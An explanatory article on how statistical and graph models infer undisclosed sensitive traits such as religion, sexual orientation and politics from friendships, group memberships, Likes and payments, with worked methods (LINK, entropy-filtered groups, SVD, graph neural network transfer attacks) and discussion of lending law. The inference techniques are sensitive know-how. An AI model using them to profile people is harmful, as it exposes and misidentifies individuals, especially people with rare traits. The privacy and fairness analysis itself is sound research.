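# Can models be kept from inferring sensitive traits from social ties, likes and co-occurrence?

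## What counts as inferring a sensitive trait, and what do the prohibitions forbid?

Attribute inference means predicting something a person has not disclosed, using other data about them. The predictions that cause concern are about religion, ethnicity, health, politics or sexual orientation, and they are often based on social data such as a person's friends, groups, likes and purchases. Many laws and company policies forbid organizations from collecting or acting on such facts. Some of these rules, including the American ones on lending, date from the 1970s, when the obvious way to learn an applicant's religion was to ask the applicant.

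Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. Neither the application form nor the lender's data records religion, but applicants let the lender see whom they pay from their bank accounts and which pages they like on a social network. One applicant, Anna, pays a piano teacher and a caterer. She has never paid a congregation, but most of the teacher's other customers and most of the caterer's pay the same one. The model gives Anna a lower score than it gives an applicant with the same income and debts. Whether the lender has "used her religion" depends on which of at least three things people mean by the phrase.

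### The trait and what stands in for it

A *sensitive trait* is a fact about a person that many would keep private or that law singles out. A *protected attribute* is a sensitive trait on which discrimination law forbids lenders, employers and others to base certain decisions. For American lenders, the protected attributes are listed in Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights. Politics and health are not included, so if Anna's likes revealed how she votes, they would reveal a sensitive trait that is not a protected attribute under these rules.

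A *proxy* is a piece of data that is not the trait but is statistically associated with it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two uses of the word: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes an association in the population, which would exist even if no lender had ever built a model, while the second describes what one particular model does. Tschantz also treats the association as a matter of degree, and there are so many ways to measure it that an auditor who went "proxy fishing" could accuse almost any variable of being a proxy. A model can also combine several variables into a proxy, even if each looks innocent on its own.

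A *relational proxy* lies in a person's connections. It helps to picture these as a network, which consists of nodes (here people, groups, pages and shops) and edges, the lines that join them. Relational proxies come in three forms:

- Friendship is an edge that runs directly between two people. A regular payment from one person to another can serve much the same purpose.
- Co-membership joins two people through a group to which both belong, even if they have never met.
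- Co-occurrence is a link between items. Two pages or two payees turn up together in many people's records, so the presence of one says something about the other. Anna's piano teacher is a proxy of this form.

Friendship and co-membership can indicate a trait because of *homophily*, the tendency of connected people to share traits. Co-occurrence can indicate one because people who share a trait often share tastes and suppliers too. Anna need not have disclosed the trait herself. Her record includes only the piano teacher, and other people's records link that teacher to the trait.

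### Recoverable, represented, used

A trait is *recoverable* when someone who holds the data could predict it better than by guessing. It is *represented* when the model's internal description of the person encodes it. It is *used* when the decision depends on it. People arguing about profiling easily confuse the three, even though each requires different evidence.

Recoverability comes in degrees, and accuracy, the usual measure, is a bad way to measure it. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and it can't be interpreted without the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gave three language models prompts with some sign that the user was Black, and asked each model for the user's race. One model, OLMo-2, answered "White" to almost every prompt in which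 the sign was only implicit, such as a name or a dialect. In a population that is 90 percent White, always answering "White" would be 90 percent accurate but would identify no Black users.

Two other measures avoid this problem. *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets 0.5, the same as chance, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUC compares one person from each group, it does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing studies of different populations. But it does not measure what happens when someone sets a cutoff score and flags everyone above it. *Precision* does. It is the share of people flagged as having the trait who do have it, and it is the measure that matters most to anyone wrongly flagged. At the same AUC, precision can be high for a common trait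 and very low for a rare one.

A *representation* is the list of numbers a model uses internally to describe a person, item or text. The lender's model might turn Anna's payees and likes into a few hundred numbers, which later steps turn into a score. Training, not a designer, determines what these numbers stand for, and they may or may not preserve a trait that is recoverable from the raw data. Researchers usually check with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train to predict the trait from the representation. If the probe does well, the information is there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of the method that a probe can do badly either because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to find it.

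Asking a model to name a user's trait is a weaker check, because a model can fail to name the trait and still treat people differently based on it. In the study of demographic cues, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3 percent of Black users when the prompt stated their race, 9.7 percent when the only sign was dialect, and under 2 percent when the only sign was the topic of an earlier conversation. But *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar cues, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, do shift the recommendations that models give, and that larger changes in certain internal layers go with larger shifts. The two studies used different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable.

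A model can also represent a trait without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) set up tasks in which a linguistic property could not help the model find the answer, and probes still recovered the property reliably. A representation can retain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. So a probe that finds religion in the lender's model would show that the lender faces a risk, but not that religion put Anna at a disadvantage.

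To show that a model uses a proxy, someone has to change the proxy and check whether the output changes. Let P be the proxy and Ŷ the model's output, here a refusal. Tschantz distinguishes Pr(Ŷ | P = p), how often the model refuses applicants whose proxy happens to have the value p, from Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)), how often it would refuse if an experimenter set the proxy to p and left everything else alone. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, people who like a certain choir's page may be refused more often because they also tend to have lower incomes, and income is an input to the model. If adding or removing the like in their records doesn't change the score, the model does not use the like.

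*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) turns this into a formal definition. Proxy use occurs when an intermediate computation in a program is strongly associated with the protected information and causally influences the output. Because the computation can be intermediate, the definition covers a model that combines a dozen payees, each only faintly associated with religion, into a proxy for it. The experiments on implicit personalization come close to demonstrating proxy use in language models, because when the researchers suppressed the internal signal that tracked the cues, they also suppressed the shift in recommendations.

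Suppose the payments to the piano teacher do move Anna's score. Experiments on the model alone can't show why. People who can afford piano lessons may tend to repay, or may tend to overspend. Or the payments may stand in for membership of a congregation whose members defaulted more often in the lender's past data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a bank whose model never sees skin color but relies on postcode. It quotes Barocas and Selbst on the underlying problem, which is that criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership. Barocas and Selbst explain that researchers call this redundant encoding, meaning that other data happen to encode membership of the group. The encoding may lie in one closely correlated item, such as postcode, or be spread over many, in which case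 the trait is still recoverable after one of them is deleted. On a strict reading, a decision depends on the trait only if the proxy affects the decision *because* it stands for the trait. A loose reading requires only that the proxy affects the decision and is closely associated with the trait. Much of the legal disagreement is about which reading a rule adopts.

### Four kinds of prohibition

| Prohibition | What it forbids | Which event it addresses |
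|---|---|---|
| Input ban | Giving the trait to the model as data | Recovery, but only by the most direct route |
| Inference ban | Predicting or deriving the trait | The step from recoverable to represented |
| Use ban | Letting a decision depend on the trait, given or inferred | Use |
| Effect test | Outcomes that differ between groups without good reason | None of the three directly: it looks at results |

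Lending has clear examples of most of these. The American input ban is in CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, which forbids lenders, with a few exceptions, to ask applicants about their religion, race, color, sex or national origin. The ban applies to asking, and the official commentary allows lenders to learn some of the same information indirectly. For example, a lender that may not ask about marital status may still ask about alimony or the co-signers of a debt, even though the reply may disclose a spouse. Anna's lender asked nothing about religion and so appears to comply.

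The European Union's new consumer credit directive goes further. According to a European Parliament summary, credit checks should not include the special categories of data in the EU's privacy law, such as religion, health and political opinions, and social networks do not count as a permitted external source. The directive also bars lenders from processing social-network data they find in credit databases, according to the copy hosted by Lawplayer. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Such a ban on using a whole source of relational proxies as input is unusual. It would keep Anna's likes out of the model, but not necessarily her payees, because a lender may still look at evidence of income and financial commitments, and a bank statement shows both along with payees such as the piano teacher.

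An inference ban would forbid the lender to work out Anna's religion, even if it never used the result. Regulation B has no explicit rule of this kind. Its commentary explains that one section governs what a creditor may gather and the next governs how it may use information, but neither clearly covers deriving a trait from lawfully gathered data. The regulation even allows inference in one case, where a lender testing its own compliance may record some traits from "visual observation or surname" if an applicant declines to state them. An inference ban without exceptions would outlaw that kind of checking. The ban would also have to define inferring. A lender that computes a "religion score" for each applicant is clearly inferring religion, but it is much less clear whether a lender is doing so when religion merely happens to be readable, by someone with a probe, from a few hundred unlabeled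 numbers.

The use ban in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) forbids a creditor to consider religion, among other traits, "in any aspect of a credit transaction". The CFPB's 2026 rule kept that wording but changed the treatment of proxies. The new commentary covers neutral criteria only where they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. On its face, it does not cover the pattern that the training procedure found in old loans, because nobody at Anna's lender had that intention.

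An effects test would apply to it, because such a test needs no finding about intent or about the inside of the model. The test is whether a neutral policy falls harder on one group, and whether the lender has a legitimate business reason for it. Regulation B had referred to an effects test since 1977. The CFPB deleted the reference in its 2026 rule, reasoning that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits and has no language about effects. It also worried that fear of liability would push lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. Many objectors argued that intent is hardest to prove with automated credit models. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing claims based on effects in August. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback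 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side, announced a suit over the CFPB's change by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers on October 29.

Each of these prohibitions would have made some difference to a loan officer working from a paper form. It is unclear which of them still constrain a lender whose model can infer the trait from data the lender is allowed to hold. That depends first on how much a person's friends, groups, likes and purchases reveal about the trait.

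## How do friends and groups reveal a trait?

In 2009, people on Facebook or the photo-sharing site Flickr could make their profiles private, but the public groups they joined still listed them as members, and their friends' public pages still linked to them. *To Join or Not to Join* (Zheleva and Getoor, 2009) measured how much a stranger could learn from those lists and links. The paper's imagined attacker sees every friendship and group membership in a network, plus the trait of each person with a public profile, and tries to predict the trait for everyone else.

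The two computer scientists tested this on people whose traits they already knew. They hid the trait for a random half of the users, applied each method, and measured the share of hidden values it predicted correctly. In the Flickr data, which covered 9,179 users from 55 countries, the trait was country. In the Facebook data, which covered all 1,598 first-year students at a small college, the traits were gender and political views, which 965 of the students had stated. Country is less sensitive than religion, but the methods work the same way for any trait that some people disclose.

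### Counting friends

Any method has to beat simply predicting the most common value for everyone. On Flickr that means labeling everyone American, which is right 27.7 percent of the time.

The obvious improvement relies on homophily. To predict the trait of a person v, the attacker takes v's friends with public profiles and works out, for each possible value a,

P(v has a) = (v's public friends who have a) ÷ (all of v's public friends)

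and then picks the value with the largest share. On Flickr this was right 28.4 percent of the time, hardly better than the baseline.

A refinement called collective classification also uses friends with private profiles. It first predicts each private user's label from their public friends. It then repeatedly updates these predictions, counting the predicted labels alongside the known ones, so that information can spread along chains of private users. This method scored 28.6 percent.

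Zheleva and Getoor concluded that Flickr users don't form friendships by country, because only 23.5 percent of links joined two people from the same country. That is probably too strong, since with 55 countries, 23.5 percent could still be well above what random friendships would produce. For example, a Dutch user in a sample that is 2 percent Dutch might have friends who are 20 percent Dutch and 30 percent American. Her friends are Dutch ten times as often as chance would predict, but the rule still labels her American because it uses only the most common country among her friends. Zheleva and Getoor offer a similar alternative explanation, that one very common value may dominate most people's friendship circles.

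### Friends and groups as features

The method they call LINK doesn't count friends' traits at all. It describes each user by a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for every user in the network: 1 if the two are friends, 0 if not. The attacker knows the traits of the public users, so their rows can train an ordinary classifier. In its simplest form, such a classifier gives each entry a weight and adds up the weights of a person's friends:

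score(v) = b + Σ w_u · x_vu

Here x_vu is 1 if v and u are friends, w_u is the weight learned in training for friendship with u, and b is a constant. If most of u's friends with public profiles are Brazilian, w_u is positive for Brazil. The formula doesn't use u's own country, so friendship with u would still be a relational proxy for being Brazilian even if u were Norwegian or had a private profile. LINK was right for 56.5 percent of the private Flickr users, about twice as often as the friend majority.

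GROUP applies the same idea to groups instead of friends, and its accuracy was 63.5 percent. Using both together on Flickr raised accuracy to 64.8 percent, which is not a statistically significant gain.

The average user in the sample belonged to 162 groups, and many of these are useless for predicting a country. To pick out the useful ones, Zheleva and Getoor measured how mixed each group h is by its entropy:

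Entropy(h) = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the group's public members who come from country i. A group whose public members all come from one country has an entropy of 0. An even split between two countries gives 1, and a 90–10 split gives about 0.47. The cutoff that worked best was 0.5, so a two-country group passes only if about 89 percent or more of its public members come from the same country. Zheleva and Getoor also dropped groups with too few public profiles for the entropy to be reliable. With the groups that remained, 83.6 percent of the predictions were right, but there were predictions for only 51 percent of the private users. The others belonged to none of the selected groups.

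The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right.

| Method | Flickr: country | Facebook: gender | Facebook: political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest value | 27.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Friend majority | 28.4 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Collective classification | 28.6 | 50.4 | 56.3 |
| LINK | 56.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| GROUP, all groups | 63.5 | 73.4 | 45.2 |
| GROUP, selected groups, about half of private users | 83.6 | 77.2 | 46.6 |
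| LINK and GROUP together | 64.8 | 72.5 | 57.8 |

The 83.6 percent figure covers different people from the 63.5 percent, and they may simply be easier to predict. If the version with all groups did equally well on that half, its overall figure of 63.5 percent implies that it was right only about 43 percent of the time for everyone else. The risk would then be very uneven, with an attacker right much more often about people in the telling groups than about the rest.

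Users also can't easily tell which groups reveal a trait. Some of the homogeneous groups had obvious names, such as "Beautiful NC", but another was called "::PONX::", which turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine. One of its members claimed on his profile to be from all over the world, but Zheleva and Getoor concluded from the group that he was most likely from Mexico.

They then tested what would happen if users with private profiles joined no low-entropy groups. GROUP no longer clearly beat the baseline. This is encouraging, but it assumes that all private users avoid such groups at once and know exactly which ones to avoid. In practice, a group's makeup changes as people join and leave, and members can't see its entropy.

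The whole design also has a problem, which Zheleva and Getoor acknowledge. The people whose traits they hid had all chosen to disclose them, and people who keep a trait private may be different. In their example, public profiles might mention flu and fever, while HIV appears only in private ones. A classifier trained on the public profiles would then never have seen HIV, the value that matters most. The reported accuracies could therefore be too high for people with the most sensitive traits.

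No method predicted political views significantly better than the baseline of 56.5 percent, which is the share of students who called themselves liberal or very liberal. When the task was only to tell liberals from everyone else, LINK got 61.8 percent. The methods did poorly partly because the friendships showed almost no political homophily. Links joined students with the same label 40.3 percent of the time, compared with about 38 percent if students had chosen friends with no regard to politics and each political group had been equally sociable. The result for GROUP, which fell below the baseline, is less informative because the Facebook data contained no real groups. Zheleva and Getoor treated a shared favorite book, film or musician as a group, and they suggest that the tastes of first-year students may have little to do with their politics.

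### How friends of friends can reveal gender

Friend majority predicted gender no better than chance, and the network showed no gender homophily, since 49.9 percent of friendships joined two people of the same gender. But LINK reached 68.6 percent on the same network, so the friendships must have contained some other signal.

Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, identified a likely candidate, which they named monophily, or "love of one". Some people have friends mostly of one gender, whether or not it is their own. If u is a man whose friends are nearly all women, then a friend of his whose gender we don't know is probably a woman, like his other friends and unlike him.

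Suppose Robin hides her gender and has four friends, two women and two men. The friend majority is a tie. Now look at the friends' other friends whose gender is public:

| Robin's friend | Other female friends | Other male friends | (female + 1) ÷ (male + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Bea | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| Carl | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Dan | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Altenburger and Ugander worked out what LINK does with such data when the classifier is naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each friend as a separate piece of evidence. In a large, sparse network with equal numbers of women and men, the score is approximately

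score(v) = Σ log[(F_u + 1) ÷ (M_u + 1)]

up to a constant, where the sum runs over v's friends, and F_u and M_u are the numbers of women and men among u's friends with public gender. Adding 1 prevents a division by zero when a friend has no male friends. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so in Robin's case the odds that she is a woman are 10 × 6 × 8 × 5, or 2,400 to 1. That is far too confident. If all four friends know Robin through the same women's choir, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. But the direction is right, and the genders of Alice, Bea, Carl and Dan play no part in it.

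To measure monophily, Altenburger and Ugander compared how much people's friendships vary with how much they would vary by chance. Let h be the share of women's friendships that are with other women, which is the usual index of homophily. If every woman had the same tendency h, the number of female friends among a woman's d friends would have a variance of d·h·(1 − h). They allow for extra variation with a parameter φ:

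variance = d · h · (1 − h) · (1 + (d − 1) · φ)

A φ of 0 means there is no monophily. At Amherst College, h was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, and φ was 0.04 for both. Even a φ of 0.04 matters when people have many friends. If students had 80 friends each, half of them women on average, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.5 female friends, and a φ of 0.04 would raise it to about 9. Roughly one student in ten would then have at least 55 female friends or at most 25, compared with about one in a thousand without monophily.

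Altenburger and Ugander found this extra variation at all 97 colleges in a 2005 Facebook dataset. A majority vote among friends predicted gender better at colleges with higher homophily, while a vote among friends of friends did better at colleges with higher monophily. They also generated artificial networks to vary the two properties separately. With monophily and no homophily, the methods that rely on direct friends had no predictive power, while LINK and the friends-of-friends vote did well. With homophily alone, all the methods did well.

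Monophily very likely explains why LINK succeeded in predicting gender where the friend majority failed. The college networks are not the one that Zheleva and Getoor used, but they are the same kind of network, and the simulations show that monophily is enough to produce the pattern. Whether it also explains the result for country on Flickr is much less clear, because Altenburger and Ugander tested only gender. Ordinary homophily could explain the Flickr result, either alone or together with monophily. A Dutch user's Dutch friends probably have many other Dutch friends, so LINK gives those friendships a weight for the Netherlands, and a few of them can outweigh a larger number of American friends whose own friends come from many countries. The majority rule does not use that information.

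Monophily makes the trait harder to protect. Robin's perfectly balanced set of friends doesn't help her, because the signal lies in friendships that other people have with each other. Limits on what each person may disclose can also miss this signal. Altenburger and Ugander looked at a survey of American high schools that let each student name up to five male and five female friends. This quota doesn't restrict who names a given student. A student named only by girls still has a lopsided set of incoming ties, and LINK could still predict gender from such ties.

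### Which traits friends reveal

Friendships barely sort people by gender, so counting friends doesn't reveal it. Counting can be enough when friendships sort people more strongly by a trait. The best-known case is "Gaydar", a 2007 class project by two Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, published in First Monday in 2009 (*Volume 14, Number 10*). Their abstract, quoted on the blog FlowingData, describes 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and a single main predictor, the percentage of a user's friends who identified themselves as gay men. They used this percentage in a logistic regression, a standard method for turning a number into a probability. Gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did.

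The labels came from users' own profiles. According to Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users*, 1,544 men said they were straight, 21 bisexual and 33 gay. The Escapist, a games magazine, reported that the method worked only for gay men and did not readily identify lesbians or bisexual people. The data included only 21 bisexual men, so a model had very little to learn from about them.

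The evidence that it worked for gay men is also thinner than the headlines suggested. The students applied the model to men who had not stated an orientation, and it classified as gay ten men whom they personally knew to be gay, according to the technology site DaniWeb. They could not check the rest of the predictions, Discover noted. Ten correct answers about gay men don't show how many straight men the model wrongly flagged, which matters a great deal when a trait is rare. As an illustration, a model that caught 80 percent of the 33 gay men and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 1,544 straight men would flag about 26 gay men and 154 straight men. Its precision, the share of flagged men who are gay, would be about 14 percent. A model could therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags despite the strong correlation that Jernigan and Mistree found.

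*Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference* (Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths, 2012) compared how well a classifier could infer Twitter users' age, political affiliation and gender from their own profiles and posts, with and without the same kind of information about the accounts around them. Adding the neighbors' information significantly improved accuracy for age and political affiliation, the two traits with moderate to high homophily, but did not produce the same robust gain for gender. The neighbors' information alone predicted better than the user's alone. Someone who writes carefully neutral posts might therefore still be easier to classify from other people's posts than from their own.

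Inferring political affiliation worked on Twitter, although inferring political views had failed among the college students on Facebook. The studies differ in several ways, and Al Zamal and colleagues used neighbors' posts as well as ties, but the likeliest reason is that a tie means something different on each site. People often follow Twitter accounts because of what those accounts post, and much of that is about politics. First-year students on Facebook befriend the people in their dormitory. How much friends reveal therefore depends on the network as well as the trait, and an accuracy figure from one network is weak evidence about another.

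A mixed circle of contacts does not reliably protect a person either. Liu, Singh and Tian, in *Information Exposure From Relational Background Knowledge on Social Media*, give the example of a doctor whose community on a social media site includes more writers than people of any other occupation. A majority vote would label the doctor a writer. Their attack instead trains a small classifier on the community's members to distinguish its doctors from its writers, then applies it to whatever the target has made public, so being in the minority no longer protects the target. They tested the attack on Twitter data and report that it works on people who rarely post as well as on active users.

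### Graph neural networks

The methods so far use either friends' traits or a fixed list of friends. A graph neural network builds each node's representation partly from those of its neighbors, and so learns for itself how to combine them. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, give the general form of one step:

new Z_v = UPD(Z_v, AGG(Z_u for every neighbor u of v))

Z_v is the representation of node v. AGG combines the neighbors' representations, for example by averaging them, and UPD merges the result with v's own. A round of message passing performs this step once for every node in the network.

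Anna, the loan applicant, pays a piano teacher and a caterer but no congregation. Suppose her lender's model treats customers and payees as nodes, and payments between them as edges. To keep the arithmetic simple, each node starts with a single number, which is 1 for customers who pay the congregation and 0 for every other node. AGG averages the neighbors' numbers, and UPD adds half of that average to half of the node's own number.

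The piano teacher has five customers: Anna, three people who pay the congregation, and one who doesn't. Their numbers average 0.6, and in the first round the teacher's number rises from 0 to half of that, 0.3. The caterer serves Anna, two people who pay the congregation and one who doesn't, so the average is 0.5 and the caterer's number rises to 0.25. Anna's number is still 0 after this round, because both of her payees started at 0. In the second round it rises to half the average of 0.3 and 0.25, or about 0.14. An applicant with identical spending, but whose teacher and caterer have no customers who pay the congregation, would still be at 0.

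Real models use long lists of numbers, and training sets the rules for combining them. Two rounds are enough for information to travel from one customer to another through a shared payee, the same distance that LINK covers. Each of LINK's weights belongs to a particular person, such as Carl or Dan, so the weights are useless in a network without those people. A graph neural network instead learns a rule for combining information from neighbors, which can, at least in principle, be applied to a completely different network.

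Taipan tests that possibility. It assumes the attacker has a target network with several sensitive traits removed but the friendships and other attributes left in. The attacker also has a second network whose members' traits are known, perhaps from a public research dataset, a data broker or a leak. The attacker knows which values each trait can take, but has no access to any model trained on the target network. Earlier attacks generally assumed more. By Song and Palanisamy's account, one attack on graph neural networks needed the model's internal representations of the nodes, others needed repeated queries to the model, and several attacks on social networks needed the disclosed traits of some target users. They say a 2025 attack by Kabir and colleagues, on tables of records rather than networks, also needs repeated queries.

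The attack has two stages. First, Song and Palanisamy train a set of graph neural networks on the labeled network to predict all the traits together. Traits that tend to occur together share more of the model than traits that conflict. In the second stage, they freeze most of the model and adjust a small number of parameters to fit the target network. Since the target has no labels, they use the model's own confident predictions as labels.

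The tests used four datasets, of which only two contain real friendships. Those two come from Pokec, a Slovak social network, and each covers about 67,000 users in a separate region. The traits are region, gender and age. The other two datasets link bank or credit card customers whose accounts or payments look similar. The ranges below cover three common types of graph neural network.

| Network with known traits | Target network | Average AUC | People with every trait right |
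|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the same Pokec region | Pokec, second region | 0.77–0.80 | 50–56% |
| Pokec, first region | Pokec, second region | 0.64–0.66 | 32–35% |
| Credit card customers | German bank clients | 0.51–0.54 | 33–44% |

When both halves come from the same place, the attack is fairly strong. Random guessing based on how common each trait is would get all three right for only about 18 percent of people. Moving from one Slovak region to another lowers AUC by 0.13 to 0.16, even on the same site. In that test Taipan also had a lower AUC than plain models trained separately for each trait, which reached 0.67 to 0.73. The AUC of 0.51 to 0.54 in the last row is close to chance, and random guessing gets every trait right for 35 percent of those clients, although Song and Palanisamy describe the attack as still effective there. A labeled network from somewhere else is a real threat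 only if it closely resembles the target.

Even the strong results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from friendships. Each Pokec user's record has around 270 attributes besides the friendships, and the experiments never test the attack with the friendships removed. Song and Palanisamy found that people with more connections, and people whose neighbors share their traits, were easier to predict, which suggests that friendships contribute. They studied only networks with homophily, so their results don't show whether such an attack could exploit monophily as LINK does.

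All of these attacks need people whose traits are known to train the classifier on. Anna's lender has no record of anyone's religion, so it couldn't train a religion classifier from its own files. But its loan model is trained to predict repayment, and the lender has plenty of labels for that. If Anna's 0.14 helps to predict repayment, training will give it a weight.

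## How do likes and purchases reveal a trait?

The pages people like, the products they buy and the songs they save can point to a trait in the same way as Anna's piano teacher does. For this, a model needs only a large table of who chose what, not data on friendships. It can look in the table for items that the same people tend to choose.

The best-known study of this kind is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The study used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse a band, brand, joke or cause, and which Facebook showed publicly by default at the time. The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed the myPersonality app and shared their profiles, Likes and answers to psychological tests.

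### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The table had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the user had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. Only about 0.3 percent of the cells held a 1. In principle, a classifier could learn one weight per column, much as LINK learns one weight per friend. But for some traits it would have few people to learn from. Only 766 users had answered the question about whether their parents had separated, and a model with 55,814 weights can fit 766 answers perfectly by chance.

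Kosinski and colleagues therefore first used singular value decomposition to replace the table's thousands of columns with a small number of components. Each component is a list of weights, one for each Like, and a person's score on it is the sum of the weights of everything the person has liked. The method sets the weights so that the scores reproduce the original table as closely as possible. As a result, items liked by the same people tend to get similar weights.

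In a small example of this effect, seven people choose among four pages, and the method can keep up to two components. The first component gives the choir and the bakery a weight of 0.71 each and the other pages 0. The second gives the football club and the sports bar 0.71 each.

| People | Pages liked | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Choir and bakery | 1.41 | 0 |
| One | Choir only | 0.71 | 0 |
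| One | Bakery only | 0.71 | 0 |
| One | Football club and sports bar | 0 | 1.41 |
| One | Football club only | 0 | 0.71 |
| One | Sports bar only | 0 | 0.71 |

The person who likes only the bakery now has the same description as the person who likes only the choir. If most choir fans share a religion, a model will apply whatever it learns about them to the bakery's customer too, even though that person has never visited the choir's page.

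Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components for most traits, and 30 for sexual orientation, parental separation and drug use, where fewer users had a known answer. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(trait) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c₁ + … + b_k·c_k))

Here c₁ to c_k are the person's component scores, and the b's are weights learned from users whose trait is known. To test the model, the researchers fitted it on nine tenths of those users and predicted the trait for the remaining tenth. They repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had a prediction for every user.

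Only this last step uses the known answers. Anna's lender could therefore compute the components from its customers' payments alone and feed them to its loan model.

### What the Likes revealed

Predictions from Likes had an AUC of 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans and 0.93 for gender. The AUC was 0.88 for distinguishing gay from straight men and 0.75 for distinguishing gay from straight women. It was 0.85 for political party and 0.82 for distinguishing Christians from Muslims. The weakest result was 0.60 for parental separation, though it is surprising that Likes can predict this at all.

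Few of these predictions relied on obvious Likes, since fewer than 5 percent of the users labeled gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay". The model instead used popular items that were each slightly more common among gay users, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. One such Like reveals very little by itself, but in a subsample of people with at least 300 Likes, a single randomly chosen Like gave better-than-chance predictions. Each further Like added less than the one before.

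The result for party seems to conflict with that of Zheleva and Getoor, who couldn't predict students' politics from their favorite books, films and music. They studied fewer than a thousand first-year students at one college. Kosinski and colleagues had political labels for almost ten thousand users across the country and compared only two camps, which is easier because it leaves out people in the middle, who are the hardest to place.

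### Why most of the people flagged can be wrong

According to the paper's abstract, the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". Each "case" is a pair of one gay man and one straight man, so the figure is not the percentage of men classified correctly. Real populations aren't split evenly like this. In this sample, 4.3 percent of the men were labeled gay.

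If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.88 means that the average gay man scores 1.66 standard deviations above the average straight man. A cutoff that identifies 80 percent of gay men is 0.84 standard deviations below their average, or 0.82 above the average for straight men. About 21 percent of straight men score above this cutoff.

Among 10,000 men, 430 would be gay, and the model would flag 344 of them. It would also flag about 1,970 of the 9,570 straight men, so only about 15 percent of the flagged men would be gay.

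The same calculation for the other traits shows how much the result depends on the base rate. Each row uses the base rate from the study's sample and assumes a cutoff that identifies 80 percent of the people with the trait.

| Group flagged | Compared with | AUC | Base rate | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | White Americans | 0.95 | 16% | 7% | 69% |
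| Gay men | Straight men | 0.88 | 4.3% | 21% | 15% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.85 | 35% | 27% | 62% |
| Muslims | Christians | 0.82 | 10% | 33% | 21% |
| Lesbians | Straight women | 0.75 | 2.4% | 46% | 4% |

The model is better at ranking gay men than Republicans, yet a "Republican" flag is about four times as likely to be right. A stricter cutoff helps, at a price. One that catches only 20 percent of gay men would flag 86 of them and about 59 straight men, for a precision of 59 percent, and would miss the other 344. (That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, because it concerns their extreme ends.)

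Such a model can still be useful to the people who run it when its precision is low. Even at 15 percent precision, a flagged man is three and a half times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. That would be good enough for an advertiser, since showing an ad to the wrong person costs almost nothing.

A wrong prediction can harm the person flagged as much as a correct one. Kosinski and colleagues point out that a prediction could threaten someone's well-being, freedom or life "even if incorrect". They mention an American retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and mailed out matching offers. In some families, vouchers for maternity clothes could endanger an unmarried woman whether or not she was pregnant. In a country that persecutes gay men, about six in seven of the men endangered by the 80 percent cutoff would be straight.

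A wrong inference is also hard to correct. The person usually doesn't know about it, and anyone who finds out can often dispute it only by disclosing the true answer. The errors also affect some people more than others. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a language model guess people's traits from their chatbot histories. Its mistakes followed stereotypes, so it exposed the traits of people who fit them and misidentified people who didn't.

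### Income and votes

Likes reveal much less about some private facts. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, applied nearly the same method to 2,623 Americans who had reported their income in a survey. They averaged 822 Likes each, compared with 170 in the 2013 study. The correlation between predicted and actual income was still only 0.27, so Likes accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in income. Predictions based on the words in people's status updates had a higher correlation, 0.41.

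Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the zip code together predicted income with a correlation of 0.42. Adding Likes did not change the correlation. The most likely explanation is that Likes predict income mostly through those other facts. For example, liking a certain brand suggests a person's age and education, which suggest their salary.

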